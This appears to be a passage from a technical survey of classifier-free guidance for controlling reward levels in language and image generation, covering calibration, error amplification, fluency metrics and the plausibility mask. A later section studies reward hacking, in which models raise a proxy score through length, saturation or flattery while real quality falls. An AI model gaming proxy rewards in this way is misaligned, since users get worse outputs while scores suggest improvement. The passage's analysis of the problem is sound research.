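These errors depend heavily on calibration. The table shows GPT-4's average error with phrases chosen for GPT-4, with phrases chosen on the other models, and with a fixed list of common adverbs from "extremely not" to "extremely".

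| Attribute | Chosen for GPT-4 | Chosen on other models | Fixed adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

The best phrase for getting formality level 3 was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 but something close to "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. Even the order of the phrases sometimes differed between models. Anyone who sets the level in the prompt therefore still has to measure what each command achieves, at least for models not trained on scored examples.

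Later researchers describe the same gap. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment methods typically push an attribute in a direction without achieving an exact intensity, and it treats the problem as reaching a target instead. *Beyond Steering* finds that existing methods rarely let a user set a concept's strength on a continuous scale. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues) extends graded testing to pairs of concepts, which matters for prompts that command several rewards at once.

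### Why one scale doesn't fit every prompt

Even if reward rises smoothly with γ, the right γ can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, in the word-rate model from the overshoot section, the commanded level might be 75 words of praise out of 100 for two different prompts. For the first, about an ordinary hotel, the praise rate is 0.5 without the reward token and 0.6 with it. For the second, which mentions broken heating, the rates are 0.2 and 0.3. Plain conditioning therefore undershoots the commanded level on both prompts.

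On the first prompt, the odds of praise are 1.5^γ, so reaching a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3) requires γ ≈ 2.7. On the second prompt, the odds start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of about 1.71 for each unit of γ.

| γ | Ordinary hotel | Broken heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 3.9 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The scale that suits the first prompt leaves the second 23 words short. At γ = 3.9 the average over the two prompts is 0.75, so the average bias is zero even though both prompts miss by about 8 words. The grid should therefore report how much the average differs between prompts, separately from how much outputs vary for the same prompt.

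In this model, the right scale for a prompt has a formula. Write L for the log-odds of praise, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

γ = (L of the target − L unconditioned) / (L conditioned − L unconditioned)

The two rates are enough to calculate γ. In this example a program could read them directly from the token probabilities, but a real scorer grades finished texts, so estimating the rates requires generating and scoring a few texts from each branch. With sixteen reviews from each branch, the standard error would be about 0.4 for the ordinary hotel's γ and about 0.03 for its achieved rate. The errors are that large because the target lies well beyond both measured rates, and extrapolating magnifies the noise in them.

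Those 32 reviews take as much computation as 16 guided ones, since guidance runs the network twice per token. That is negligible for a prompt that a company will use thousands of times, but answering a chat message that nobody will send again would take 17 times as much computation, not counting the scorer. Real rewards probably don't follow the formula exactly either, and testing five scales with 16 guided outputs each would require 80 guided outputs per prompt.

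Someone who can score many outputs might prefer to generate a batch and keep the one closest to the target. This works poorly with plain conditioning in this example, because only about 0.1% of reviews from the 0.6 branch contain 75 or more words of praise. Choosing a rough γ and then selecting from a batch would take much less compute, since guidance only has to make outputs near the target likely enough to appear in the batch.

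One could also adjust γ during generation. If 40 of the first 50 words in the ordinary review are praise, 35 of the remaining 50 need to be, a rate of 0.70, which lowers γ from 2.7 to about 2.1. Repeating this after every word would correct both random drift and a poor starting value. It requires scoring the text as it is generated, which is easy for word counts but hard for qualities like helpfulness that may depend on the ending.

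Activation steering methods similarly differ in whether they fix the change they apply or the result. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* explains that standard linear steering adds the same shift every time, while spherical steering fixes the resulting concept score, a measure of how strongly the model's activations express the concept. Spherical steering therefore adapts to the starting point, as the formula for γ does. But the score it fixes is computed from the model's activations, and the finished text may still score differently.

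### Learned guidance schedules

Defenders of guidance can answer that γ needn't be constant and that a program could learn when to raise it. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* tests this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens step by step. The condition is an ordinary instruction, with no reward token.

A small separate network sets the scale 30 times per text, choosing from 13 values from γ = 1 to γ = 4 in steps of 0.25. Its inputs are how far generation has progressed, how many tokens remain masked, a task-specific measure such as the share of keywords already present, its own previous choice, and the language model's confidence. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains this controller while the language model stays unchanged. The controller receives a reward only when the text is complete, because half-masked text is a poor guide to the final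 score.

The three tasks are to write a sentence containing ten given keywords, compress a sentence to 40 to 80% of its length, and turn a positive review sentence negative or vice versa. The reward combines task success, fluency and, except on the keyword task, preservation of meaning. Fluency counts for 30 to 60% of the reward.

The table gives success rates in percent for 60 diffusion steps, on 500 test items per task. The hand-made schedules include scales that rise, fall or peak in the middle, and the learned schedule is the average of many controller runs.

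| Task | Best fixed γ | Success at that γ | Best hand-made schedule | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten keywords | 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| Length | 2 | 76.0 | 87.2 | 92.8 |
| Positive to negative | 2.5 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| Negative to positive | 2.5 | 32.8 | 38.6 | 40.2 |

The gain on length is large. The keyword gain is about what chance could produce with 500 items, and accuracy at turning sentences negative was already almost perfect. On keywords and length, the controller learned to guide most strongly in the early to middle steps. On sentiment, guidance started high, near γ = 3.5 for positive to negative, and then decreased. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a similar earlier finding, in which steering that weakens from token to token improved control without harming quality.

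With 30 diffusion steps, the advantage mostly disappears. The averaged schedule tied with the best hand-made one on keywords and had slightly lower success on the other tasks. However, a variant that gives more weight to the controller's frequent choices reached 90.0% on length, against 84.2% for the best hand-made schedule. The controller also learned different scales for 30 steps than for 60, so a schedule needs relearning when the sampler changes.

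The length task comes closer to a level test than any other guidance result on language models described here, because a sentence can miss the target range by being too long or too short. However, the task has only one target range, and it is wide. The success rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure, and a schedule that always compressed to 60% would score perfectly even though it would not follow a request for 45%.

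The learned schedules also leave the two-hotel problem unsolved. The controller receives a measure of progress, so it could in principle adapt to each text. But *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* deliberately aims for one schedule per task, arguing that adapting to individual texts would need reliable feedback during generation and might fit noise. Averaging the runs removes any such adaptation the controller had learned, so every prompt gets the same scales. To pass a level test, a controller would need to receive the commanded level as input, train on many different levels, and lose reward for both overshooting and undershooting.

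In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) come nearer to that objective, for images. Their scale is a learned function of the condition and the noise level, so different commands can get different scales. They train it to bring the samples closer to the true conditional distribution. A large constant scale often moves samples away from that distribution, even as it makes the images look better. With exact data, matching the distribution would put the achieved reward at the commanded level. In a second version, they train the scale to increase a reward that measures how well the image fits its prompt. This improves prompt alignment, but the training has no target level for the reward.

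## Effects on fluency and diversity

The tests so far measured only reward, and a model can reach the commanded reward with poor text. For example, a hotel review that repeats "excellent" forty times may score very well on positivity. Scaling the logit difference can damage text by multiplying the errors in both branches and by promoting tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

### How errors grow

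Each branch's logit is its correct value plus some error. The guided logit equals γ × conditioned − (γ − 1) × unconditioned, so guidance multiplies the two errors by γ and γ − 1. If the errors are independent and typically the same size, the guided error is √(γ² + (γ − 1)²) times as large as either one.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic for a reward-conditioned model, because one network produces both branches and probably makes similar mistakes in both. An error identical in both branches cancels out of the difference, so it keeps its original size. If the errors have correlation ρ, the multiplier is √(γ² + (γ − 1)² − 2ργ(γ − 1)).

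| γ | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

This may be part of the reason why Frans and colleagues got better results at large γ from one network than from two.

Guidance multiplies the true difference between the branches by γ, so the reward signal also grows. The signal for grammar does not grow, because "were" should be equally unlikely after "The room was" in both branches. The correct gap between a grammatical token and an ungrammatical one therefore stays the same at every γ, while the error in that gap grows.

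Suppose a grammatical token's logit is 4 higher than an ungrammatical token's in both the conditional and unconditional branches, which makes the grammatical token about 55 times as likely, and that every logit has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. At γ = 1, the ungrammatical token gets the higher logit less than once in 100 million comparisons. The rate rises to 0.6% at γ = 2, 6% at γ = 3, and 19% at γ = 5. If the errors in the two branches have a correlation of 0.9, the rate at γ = 5 drops to 0.6%.

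In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up contrastive decoding on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by having small draft models guess several tokens ahead for the full models to check. One version imitated the expert and the amateur separately and combined the imitations with the contrastive formula, which multiplies the error in the expert imitation by γ. The combination was closer to the true contrastive distribution than the expert imitation alone at only 32 to 40% of positions, and its disadvantage grew as the contrast got stronger.

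Draft models are much less accurate than full models, so these figures overstate the problem for ordinary guidance. But they do show that when the branches are inaccurate enough, omitting the contrast can approximate the ideal contrastive output better than including it.

### Rare tokens that win

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.000002 in the unconditioned branch and 0.0002 in the conditioned one. The ratio is 100, so at γ = 3 the token's weight before normalisation is 0.000002 × 100³ = 2. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 in both branches has a weight of 0.5. If every other token also has a ratio close to 1, guidance raises the rare token's probability from 0.0002 to about 0.67.

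| γ | Probability of the rare token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 2.5 | 17% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 99.5% |

Even 2% adds up if it applies at many positions. A stray token can also lead to further errors, because both branches condition on it when they predict later tokens.

A ratio of 100 is often an error. With five equal bins, the largest valid ratio at the start of a text is 5, which would give this token a weight of only 0.00025 at γ = 3. Later in the text, a larger ratio can be valid. If the text so far has reduced the chance of reaching the top bin to 1%, a token that guaranteed the top bin would have a ratio of 100.

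Training does little to correct errors in the probabilities of rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.000002 turns up about twice in a million positions, so getting its probability wrong by a factor of 20 barely affects the training loss. A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, and a single inaccurate ratio between the two contrasted probabilities can make the decoder choose a bad token.

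Li and colleagues give a real example from contrastive decoding. In a context where "1961" was the correct continuation, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. This implausible token had the largest log-probability difference of any token. With the same two probabilities, the guidance formula would give it a weight of about 0.0001 at γ = 2 and about 4 at γ = 3.

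### The plausibility mask

Li and colleagues solve this by keeping only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. In guidance, the conditioned branch takes the expert's place. In the rare-token example, the most likely token has probability 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.05. The rare token's conditioned probability is 0.0002, so the mask removes it at every γ.

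The cutoff rises with the model's confidence. If the conditioned branch gives one token a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach the cutoff, so guidance has no effect. When the branch spreads probability more evenly, many tokens pass the cutoff and guidance can affect which one is chosen.

The original contrastive score is only the difference between the expert's and the amateur's log-probabilities, so it can rank bad tokens above one that both models predict with high probability. Li and colleagues' models, for example, split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 1, so its score is close to zero and bad continuations score higher. Guidance is less prone to this problem because its formula keeps the unconditioned probability.

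Li and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL with and without the mask. Their diversity score measures how rarely a text repeats its own phrases, and MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. Both have a maximum of 1.

| | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 0.89 | 0.92 | 17.8 |
| Without the mask | 1.00 | 0.01 | about 200,000 |

The unmasked text gets a perfect diversity score because random tokens rarely repeat. This is close to a worst case for guidance because the contrastive score corresponds to an unlimited γ. The experiment also contrasted model sizes rather than reward levels. The mask seems to matter less at lower guidance scales. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used guidance to make models follow system prompts and found that the mask gave only modest gains, with tabulated results for scales from 1 to 2.

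The mask doesn't guarantee good text either. A token with a conditioned probability of 0.06 passes a cutoff of 0.05, and if its unconditioned probability is 0.0001, its weight at γ = 3 is over 20,000. The sampler would then almost always pick a token that the conditioned model would pick 6% of the time. One such token is probably harmless, but a long run of them could make the text strange even if each is plausible on its own.

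The mask also limits how far guidance can move the reward. Suppose the hotel review could continue with "superb", which has a probability of 0.01 without the reward token and 0.04 with it, and the other probabilities hardly change. The ratio of 4 implies an 80% chance that the review ends up in the top bin, compared with 40% after "excellent". But 0.04 is below the cutoff of about 0.05, so the mask removes "superb", and this step can't do better than "excellent" however large γ gets.

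A lower cutoff would let "superb" through, along with more errors. The nucleus restriction in Peysakhovich and Berman's reward-weighted guidance involves the same trade-off.

### Perplexity, diversity and human judgement

Researchers often measure fluency with perplexity. They give the finished text to a scoring model, average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, and take the exponential. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, about as hard for the scoring model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is therefore predictable, but not necessarily good.

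Repetitive text can score as far more fluent than human writing when fluency is measured by perplexity alone. Li and colleagues found that repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −3.20 (about 25) for human-written text from Wikipedia.

A fall in entropy can look like better fluency. Guidance usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so the sampler picks fewer unlikely ones. When a model scores text sampled from its own distribution, the average log-perplexity equals the entropy. The drop in entropy from 5.4 to 4.7 that Sanchez and colleagues measured would therefore reduce this perplexity by about 40% if they used bits, or about 50% if they used natural units, even if readers noticed no improvement. They also found that guidance lowered entropy to about the level of an instruction-tuned model, but favoured largely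 different tokens.

Perplexity under a different scoring model can change in the opposite direction. The hotel example allows only "excellent", "fine" and "awful", all grammatical. In the table, the effective number of choices is the exponential of the entropy, and the last two columns use the conditioned and unconditioned branches as scoring models.

| γ | Effective number of choices | Perplexity, conditioned scorer | Perplexity, unconditioned scorer |
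|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 2.38 | 3.51 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 2.39 | 4.02 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 2.46 | 4.68 |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the reviews' perplexity under a scorer that is given the condition but raises it under one that isn't, although the grammar is perfect throughout. The unconditioned scorer assigns the guided reviews lower probability because they are unusually positive. Most published studies use an outside model that isn't given the condition, so some of the increase in perplexity they report may reflect the attribute the user asked for rather than worse fluency.

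Diversity also has several meanings. Li and colleagues' score measures repetition within a text, whereas other studies compare several outputs for the same prompt. A model that writes the same varied review every time scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. Guidance can make outputs less varied even when both branches are exact and the reward stays the same, as in the example of strings with exactly one *a*.

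### Toxicity and sentiment on GPT-2

The best evidence on attribute control comes from the 2021 DExperts experiments, in which Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 away from toxic text. They measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. For diversity, they counted the distinct three-word sequences across 25 continuations of each prompt, relative to text length. Both steered versions used a weight α of 2.

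| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | 0.314 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| Base model minus anti-expert | 0.352 | 52.0 | 0.73 |

With both an expert and an anti-expert, perplexity rose by 27% and diversity hardly changed. Human raters who compared 240 pairs of continuations from this version and plain GPT-2 found the two equally fluent. The rise in perplexity was therefore either too small for people to notice or not a loss of fluency.

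The last row amounts to guidance at γ = 3, because the base model also serves as the expert. Its output has twice the perplexity of plain GPT-2's and is clearly less diverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that contrasting the base model with the anti-expert is less effective than contrasting an expert with an anti-expert. The anti-expert learned from online comments and the base model from general web text, so their difference includes everything that distinguishes comments from web pages. When the expert and anti-expert have both learned from comments, most of this difference cancels.

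A reward-conditioned model should have an advantage here, since its high-reward and low-reward branches come from one network and usually from one dataset. This is an inference from how the methods work, which the DExperts experiments didn't test.

Liu and colleagues also restricted the steered model to tokens in the 0.9 nucleus of the base model. This kept unlikely tokens from being chosen, so their results don't show how the steered model would behave without any restriction.

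For sentiment, DExperts tested weights from −3.4 to 3.4 and found a smooth trade-off between positivity and perplexity. The paper used a weight of 3.2, near the point where further increases in perplexity began to bring smaller gains in positivity. On neutral prompts, this raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94%. Perplexity averaged 45.8 across the neutral and negative prompts, compared with 29.3 for plain GPT-2. The smooth trade-off makes the weight easier to use as a control, because perplexity rises gradually, at least with the nucleus restriction in place.

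When the prompt was negative and the steering positive, the case that needed the most steering, human raters again contradicted the perplexity ranking. They judged the steered text more fluent and more on topic than plain GPT-2's.

Average perplexity also can't distinguish a method that slightly harms every text from one that ruins a few. PPLM, an older method that steers a model by changing its internal activations, averaged 142 for positive sentiment, which Liu and colleagues traced to occasional outputs with extremely high perplexity. The distinction matters for guidance because a rare token selected under guidance would ruin a few texts without affecting the rest.

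### Code, reasoning and chat in 2023

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance with the prompt itself as the condition, so their results apply to reward tokens only by analogy. Their programming test gives an unusually concrete measure of diversity, because software tests show whether each generated program works. The table gives the percentage of 164 problems that CodeGen-350M, a small code model, solved at a sampling temperature of 0.2.

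| γ | One attempt | Best of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |

The gain on a single attempt at γ = 1.1 is about one problem, which could easily be chance. With 100 attempts, the success rate falls as γ rises above 1. Sanchez and colleagues found that many problems the unguided model solved occasionally were never solved with guidance. Someone who generates many candidates and keeps the best would therefore lose more from guidance than someone who takes the first output.

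"Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance" tested WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B on arithmetic problems, with the models writing out their reasoning before answering. Small guidance scales increased both accuracy and the share of outputs that ended in a readable answer. At large scales, the answers stayed readable but the reasoning got worse and accuracy fell, so checking only the format of the output would have missed the decline.

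Their chat experiment is closer to attribute control. The system prompt asked GPT4All-J, an early open chat model, to respond in a particular way, such as sadly, and the subtracted branch used the model's default system prompt. Volunteers compared guided and unguided answers at scales from 1 to 6. At γ = 3, they preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the system prompt. For relevance to the user's question, the split was 52 to 48, and relevance didn't decline until γ reached 4.

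The evidence is weaker than Sanchez and colleagues suggest when they call this a clear win without a trade-off. The experiment collected 611 votes, roughly 100 per scale, so the 52% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The volunteers judged only how well the answers followed the two prompts, not how fluent they were.

The useful scale was about 1.1 for code and 3 for chat. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, since one wrong token can break a program but not a conversation. The subtracted branches also differ. In chat, the two system prompts differ by only a few words and give similar predictions, so the logit difference is small and a larger γ is needed for the same effect. A reward token is also a small change to the prompt, so its useful scale may be closer to chat's, but the strength of its effect depends on training.

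### Results on newer models

Mu and colleagues combined guidance with the plausibility mask on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much more capable chat model than those in the earlier studies. They tested both the original model and a version trained further to follow system prompts. In one test, the system prompt contains checkable instructions about the form of the answer. In another, the conversation contains examples of unrelated tasks that might distract the model from its system prompt. The table gives pass rates in percent.

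| γ | Instructions, original | Instructions, extra training | Distractors, original | Distractors, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| 1.2 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 82.7 |
| 1.5 | 75.5 | 85.1 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 83.9 |

The original model improved a lot, and most of the gain came by γ = 1.5. The model with extra training hardly changed, and the differences were well within the margins of error of three to four points. If reward tokens behave similarly, guidance will help most when the model still responds weakly to the token after training. A model that already responds well would need the second pass through the network, and probably lose some diversity, for almost no benefit.

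These tests measure only compliance, so a clumsy answer that obeys every rule would still pass. A program can check whether an answer has the required form, and GPT-4o judged whether answers in the distractor test obeyed the system prompt. The flat results up to γ = 2 therefore rule out only a collapse severe enough to stop the model from following instructions.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) studies how to rewrite toxic text while keeping its meaning. It reports that the usual masking in contrastive decoding often suppresses too many informative tokens and produces incoherent or nonsensical text. Its alternative, soft contrastive decoding, compares a base model with a small model trained on toxic text. At each step, it lowers the logits of the tokens that the toxic model scores highest relative to the base model and leaves the rest unchanged. The more the two models' predictions differ,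 the more tokens it adjusts and the larger the adjustment.

This design largely avoids the rare-token problem because it never raises a logit. An almost impossible token can become likely only if the method penalises nearly every plausible token. The equivalent for reward control would be to lower the logits of tokens typical of low-reward text without raising those of tokens typical of high-reward text. That would probably be safer for fluency, but it would make high reward levels harder to reach.

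The formula subtracts a multiple of the absolute value of the toxic model's logits. Adding the same constant to all of those logits changes the size of the penalty but not the toxic model's probabilities, so the strength of the control depends partly on an arbitrary offset. The main results come from models trained on the rewritten text, where the average maximum toxicity of GPT-2 XL fell from 0.43 to 0.20. That procedure generates several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similar meaning, so the toxicity figures don't measure how fluent a single output from the decoding method would be.

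## Effects on reward hacking

Most scorers measure a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but the quality it stands for falls or stays the same. For example, if a scorer counts positive words, a fluent hotel review can get the maximum score without describing the room.

### What the contrast amplifies

A reward-conditioned model is trained on labels from the proxy, so its top-bin branch learns whatever top-bin texts tend to have in common. If the scorer gives higher scores to long answers, flattery or bulleted lists, this branch makes them more likely. The difference between the branches then includes these features as well as real improvements in content, and γ multiplies both.

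Some scorers reward irrelevant features. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that models built to predict people's image preferences favour attractive faces even when the image has visible artefacts.

Guidance can also amplify features that the scorer ignores. Suppose most top-bin answers in the training data come from one informal web forum. The scorer doesn't reward informality, but the top-bin token predicts it, so a larger γ makes the answers more informal. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this tendency, because it scores the model's own outputs and gives no reward for informality.

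### An example with quality and length

Suppose answers vary in quality and length, independently and with normal distributions. The average length is 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50. Measuring both features in standard deviations from their averages, the proxy reward is

0.8 × quality + 0.6 × length

which has mean 0 and variance 1. Readers want quality and dislike answers of unusual length, so the true reward is quality − 0.5 × length².

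The prompt specifies a proxy reward of 1. Answers with that reward have an average quality of 0.8 and an average length of 230 words. Suppose the conditioned branch has learned these averages and has the same spread as the unconditioned branch. Guidance then multiplies the shifts in average quality and length from the unconditioned branch by γ. The last column gives the average true reward relative to unconditioned answers.

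| γ | Quality | Length in words | Proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 230 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 260 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 290 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 350 | 5 | −0.50 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as γ increases, but the true reward peaks at γ ≈ 2.2. By γ = 5, the answers are worse than unconditioned ones.

The table probably makes large guidance scales look better than they would be in practice. Only about 1 answer in 30,000 has a quality of 4, so the network has hardly any examples to learn from, whereas writing 350 words is easy. A real model would be more likely to reach that length than that quality.

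Exact branches would make γ irrelevant, but they wouldn't prevent the hacking, because the user can still command too high a reward. A command of 5 gives the same average quality and length as the last row, and the true reward is again lower than without conditioning (−0.32). In this example, the damage depends mainly on how high the proxy reward is, regardless of whether γ or the command raised it.

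Guidance worsens the mix of quality and length if the network learns length more easily than quality. Suppose the conditioned branch has the full length shift of 0.6 but a quality shift of only 0.4, half the intended 0.8. Raising γ to 2 brings the quality shift up to 0.8 but also raises the average answer length from 230 words to 260. The gain in true reward falls from 0.22 at γ = 1 to 0.08 at γ = 2, while the proxy reward doubles.

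At the token level, length depends on how often the model stops. If the unconditioned branch stops after 10% of sentences and the top-bin branch after 8%, their answers average 10 and 12.5 sentences. If all options other than stopping are treated as one, guidance raises the average to 15.7 sentences at γ = 2, 19.8 at γ = 3 and 31.7 at γ = 5.

Guidance can lengthen answers even when both branches give the same probability of stopping. Suppose that probability is 0.10 after each sentence, and the next sentence can open in two ways. The unconditioned branch gives each opening a probability of 0.45, and the conditioned branch gives them 0.60 and 0.30. At γ = 3, the openings have weights of 1.07 and 0.13 before normalisation, while stopping keeps its weight of 0.10. The probability of stopping therefore falls to 0.077, and the average length rises from 10 sentences to 13. If the scorer gives longer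 answers higher scores, this raises the proxy reward without improving the content.

### Comparison with direct reward maximisation

Guidance is likely to cause less reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning generates outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it can find exploits that nobody has written. A reward-conditioned model learns from labelled examples, so if a nonsense phrase would earn the top score but never appears in the training data, training does not teach the top-bin branch to favour it.

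This protection is weaker when the model generates its own training data. Quark and Rewards-in-Context both score the model's outputs and then train the model on them, so if an exploit appears by chance in one round, the model can learn to associate it with the top reward label in the next.

A user can also specify a moderate reward, whereas reinforcement learning normally maximizes reward. In the molecule experiment, reinforcement learning went well past the best property list the researchers had identified for one reward function.

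Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B to maximise several rewards directly, one at a time. These included HPS, which predicts human preferences, and a reward from an object detector that checks whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but made the objects in the image less accurate, while training on the detector did the opposite. With HPS training, the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Combining the two rewards gave steadier but only partial improvement. Under every reward, the model produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

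Despite the reward hacking, every trained model scored higher than the original for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt on an outside benchmark. Training on HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. Hong and colleagues didn't test guidance, so their results show the risks of direct maximisation but not how much guidance would reduce them.

Guidance may lead to just as much reward hacking. When γ is above 1, it favours texts that neither branch would often generate, and the ratio between the branches is least reliable for those texts. Subtracting a low-reward branch makes this worse because the implied objective then has no upper bound. Conditioning on the top reward bin also favours whatever the proxy scores highest, and any exploits in the training data will be concentrated in that bin.

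### MIRO and the commanded level

The experiment that comes closest to testing these arguments is in image generation. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) trained generators with 360 million parameters on 16 million captioned images. They scored each image with seven reward models, for qualities such as beauty, human preference and agreement with the caption. They sorted each model's scores into bins holding equal numbers of images, then gave the generator each image's seven bin numbers along with its caption.

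Their guidance starts from a branch with every reward set to its highest value and adds ω times its difference from a branch with every reward set to its lowest value. This is equivalent to guidance with the low-reward branch as the baseline and γ = 1 + ω.

The table compares models trained with different rewards. ImageReward is a model that predicts human preference. GenEval, which wasn't used as a training reward, checks whether an image shows the objects, numbers, colours and positions given in the prompt.

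| Rewards in the condition | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.18 | 0.52 | 52 |
| Aesthetic score only | 6.65 | 0.00 | 33 |
| All seven | 6.28 | 1.06 | 57 |
| All except aesthetic score | 5.05 | 1.03 | 63 |

Conditioning on the aesthetic score alone produced images that scored well for beauty but often ignored the prompt. Dufour and colleagues call this reward hacking. The term fits loosely, since the aesthetic score is a proxy for beauty and GenEval doesn't measure whether the images became more beautiful. The figures do show that conditioning on one reward can badly damage a quality that the reward doesn't measure.

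Dufour and colleagues argue that conditioning on several rewards prevents this. The seven-reward model improved on the baseline in every column, but leaving out the aesthetic reward raised GenEval by another six points. The other six rewards therefore only partly offset the aesthetic reward's harm, much as Hong and colleagues found with combined rewards in reinforcement learning.

The theoretical argument for multiple rewards is weaker than it looks, because a high score on one reward can outweigh a low score on another. If the rewards are independent given the image, guidance favours images with a high sum of log-odds, one term for each reward. Dufour and colleagues conclude that images good in every respect will beat images that excel in only one. But an image with log-odds of 8 and −1 has a higher sum than an image with 3 and 3, and at ω = 2 guidance gives the first image about 7 times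 as much extra weight as the second.

Lowering the commanded aesthetic level worked better. With a model trained on a mixture of real and machine-written captions, Dufour and colleagues reduced this level from 1 to 0.625 and kept the other commanded rewards at their maximum. They also tried generating 128 images and keeping the one with the highest aesthetic score.

| Setting | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | GenEval |
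|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward at the top | 6.28 | 1.11 | 68 |
| Aesthetic level at 0.625 | 5.24 | 1.18 | 75 |
| Every reward at the top, best of 128 by aesthetic score | 6.81 | 1.04 | 63 |

This is the best evidence that a moderate command can limit hacking without retraining. As the commanded level rose from lowest to highest, the aesthetic score climbed steadily from 3.7 to 6.3, while the GenEval score peaked in between. Dufour and colleagues chose a level of 0.625 because it gave the best GenEval score, so the 75 is probably slightly inflated. A user without a benchmark like GenEval would have had no obvious way to find that level.

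Both tables vary the training, the command or the selection, not the guidance scale. In a separate sweep of the scale, six proxies for beauty, preference and agreement with the prompt peaked at around 5 to 7. Higher values oversaturated the images and made the proxy scores worse, so the decline looks like ordinary damage that the scorers could detect. The sweep doesn't include GenEval, so it can't show whether accuracy started to fall while the proxies were still rising.

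### Scorers that prefer large scales

Other image scorers miss the damage. *Guidance Matters* (2026) raised the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, with the text prompt as the condition. For a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at γ = 5.5 to 32.60 at γ = 20, although the picture visibly deteriorated. Over 100 prompts, most measures rose across this range, except for the aesthetic score and PickScore, another preference model.

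The proposed explanation is that people tend to like bright colours, so scorers trained on their choices give higher scores to the saturated images that strong guidance produces. Large guidance scales also make images match their prompts more closely, which several scorers reward.

*Guidance Matters* introduces a decoy method to show how easily this bias can mislead researchers. The decoy blanks out random words of the prompt to make an extra, weaker branch. Under HPSv2, it beat ordinary guidance at γ = 5.5 on 62% of those 100 prompts. But its effective scale was about 8.3, and it won only 48% of the time against ordinary guidance at that scale, so much of its apparent improvement came from a larger γ. A real method that reduces oversaturation won only 20% of its comparisons under HPSv2, but 56% under the aesthetic score.

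This result applies only indirectly to reward tokens, because the condition here is a description of the image. But a reward-conditioned model could have the same bias if its labels came from such a scorer. The top bin would contain more saturated images, and γ would increase the saturation further.

Checking outputs with a second scorer helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first scorer's. The aesthetic score didn't favour oversaturated images, but it handles artefacts poorly. When Hong and colleagues tested it on 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had artefacts and one that didn't, it scored the image with artefacts higher in 118 pairs.

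### Selection strength in language models

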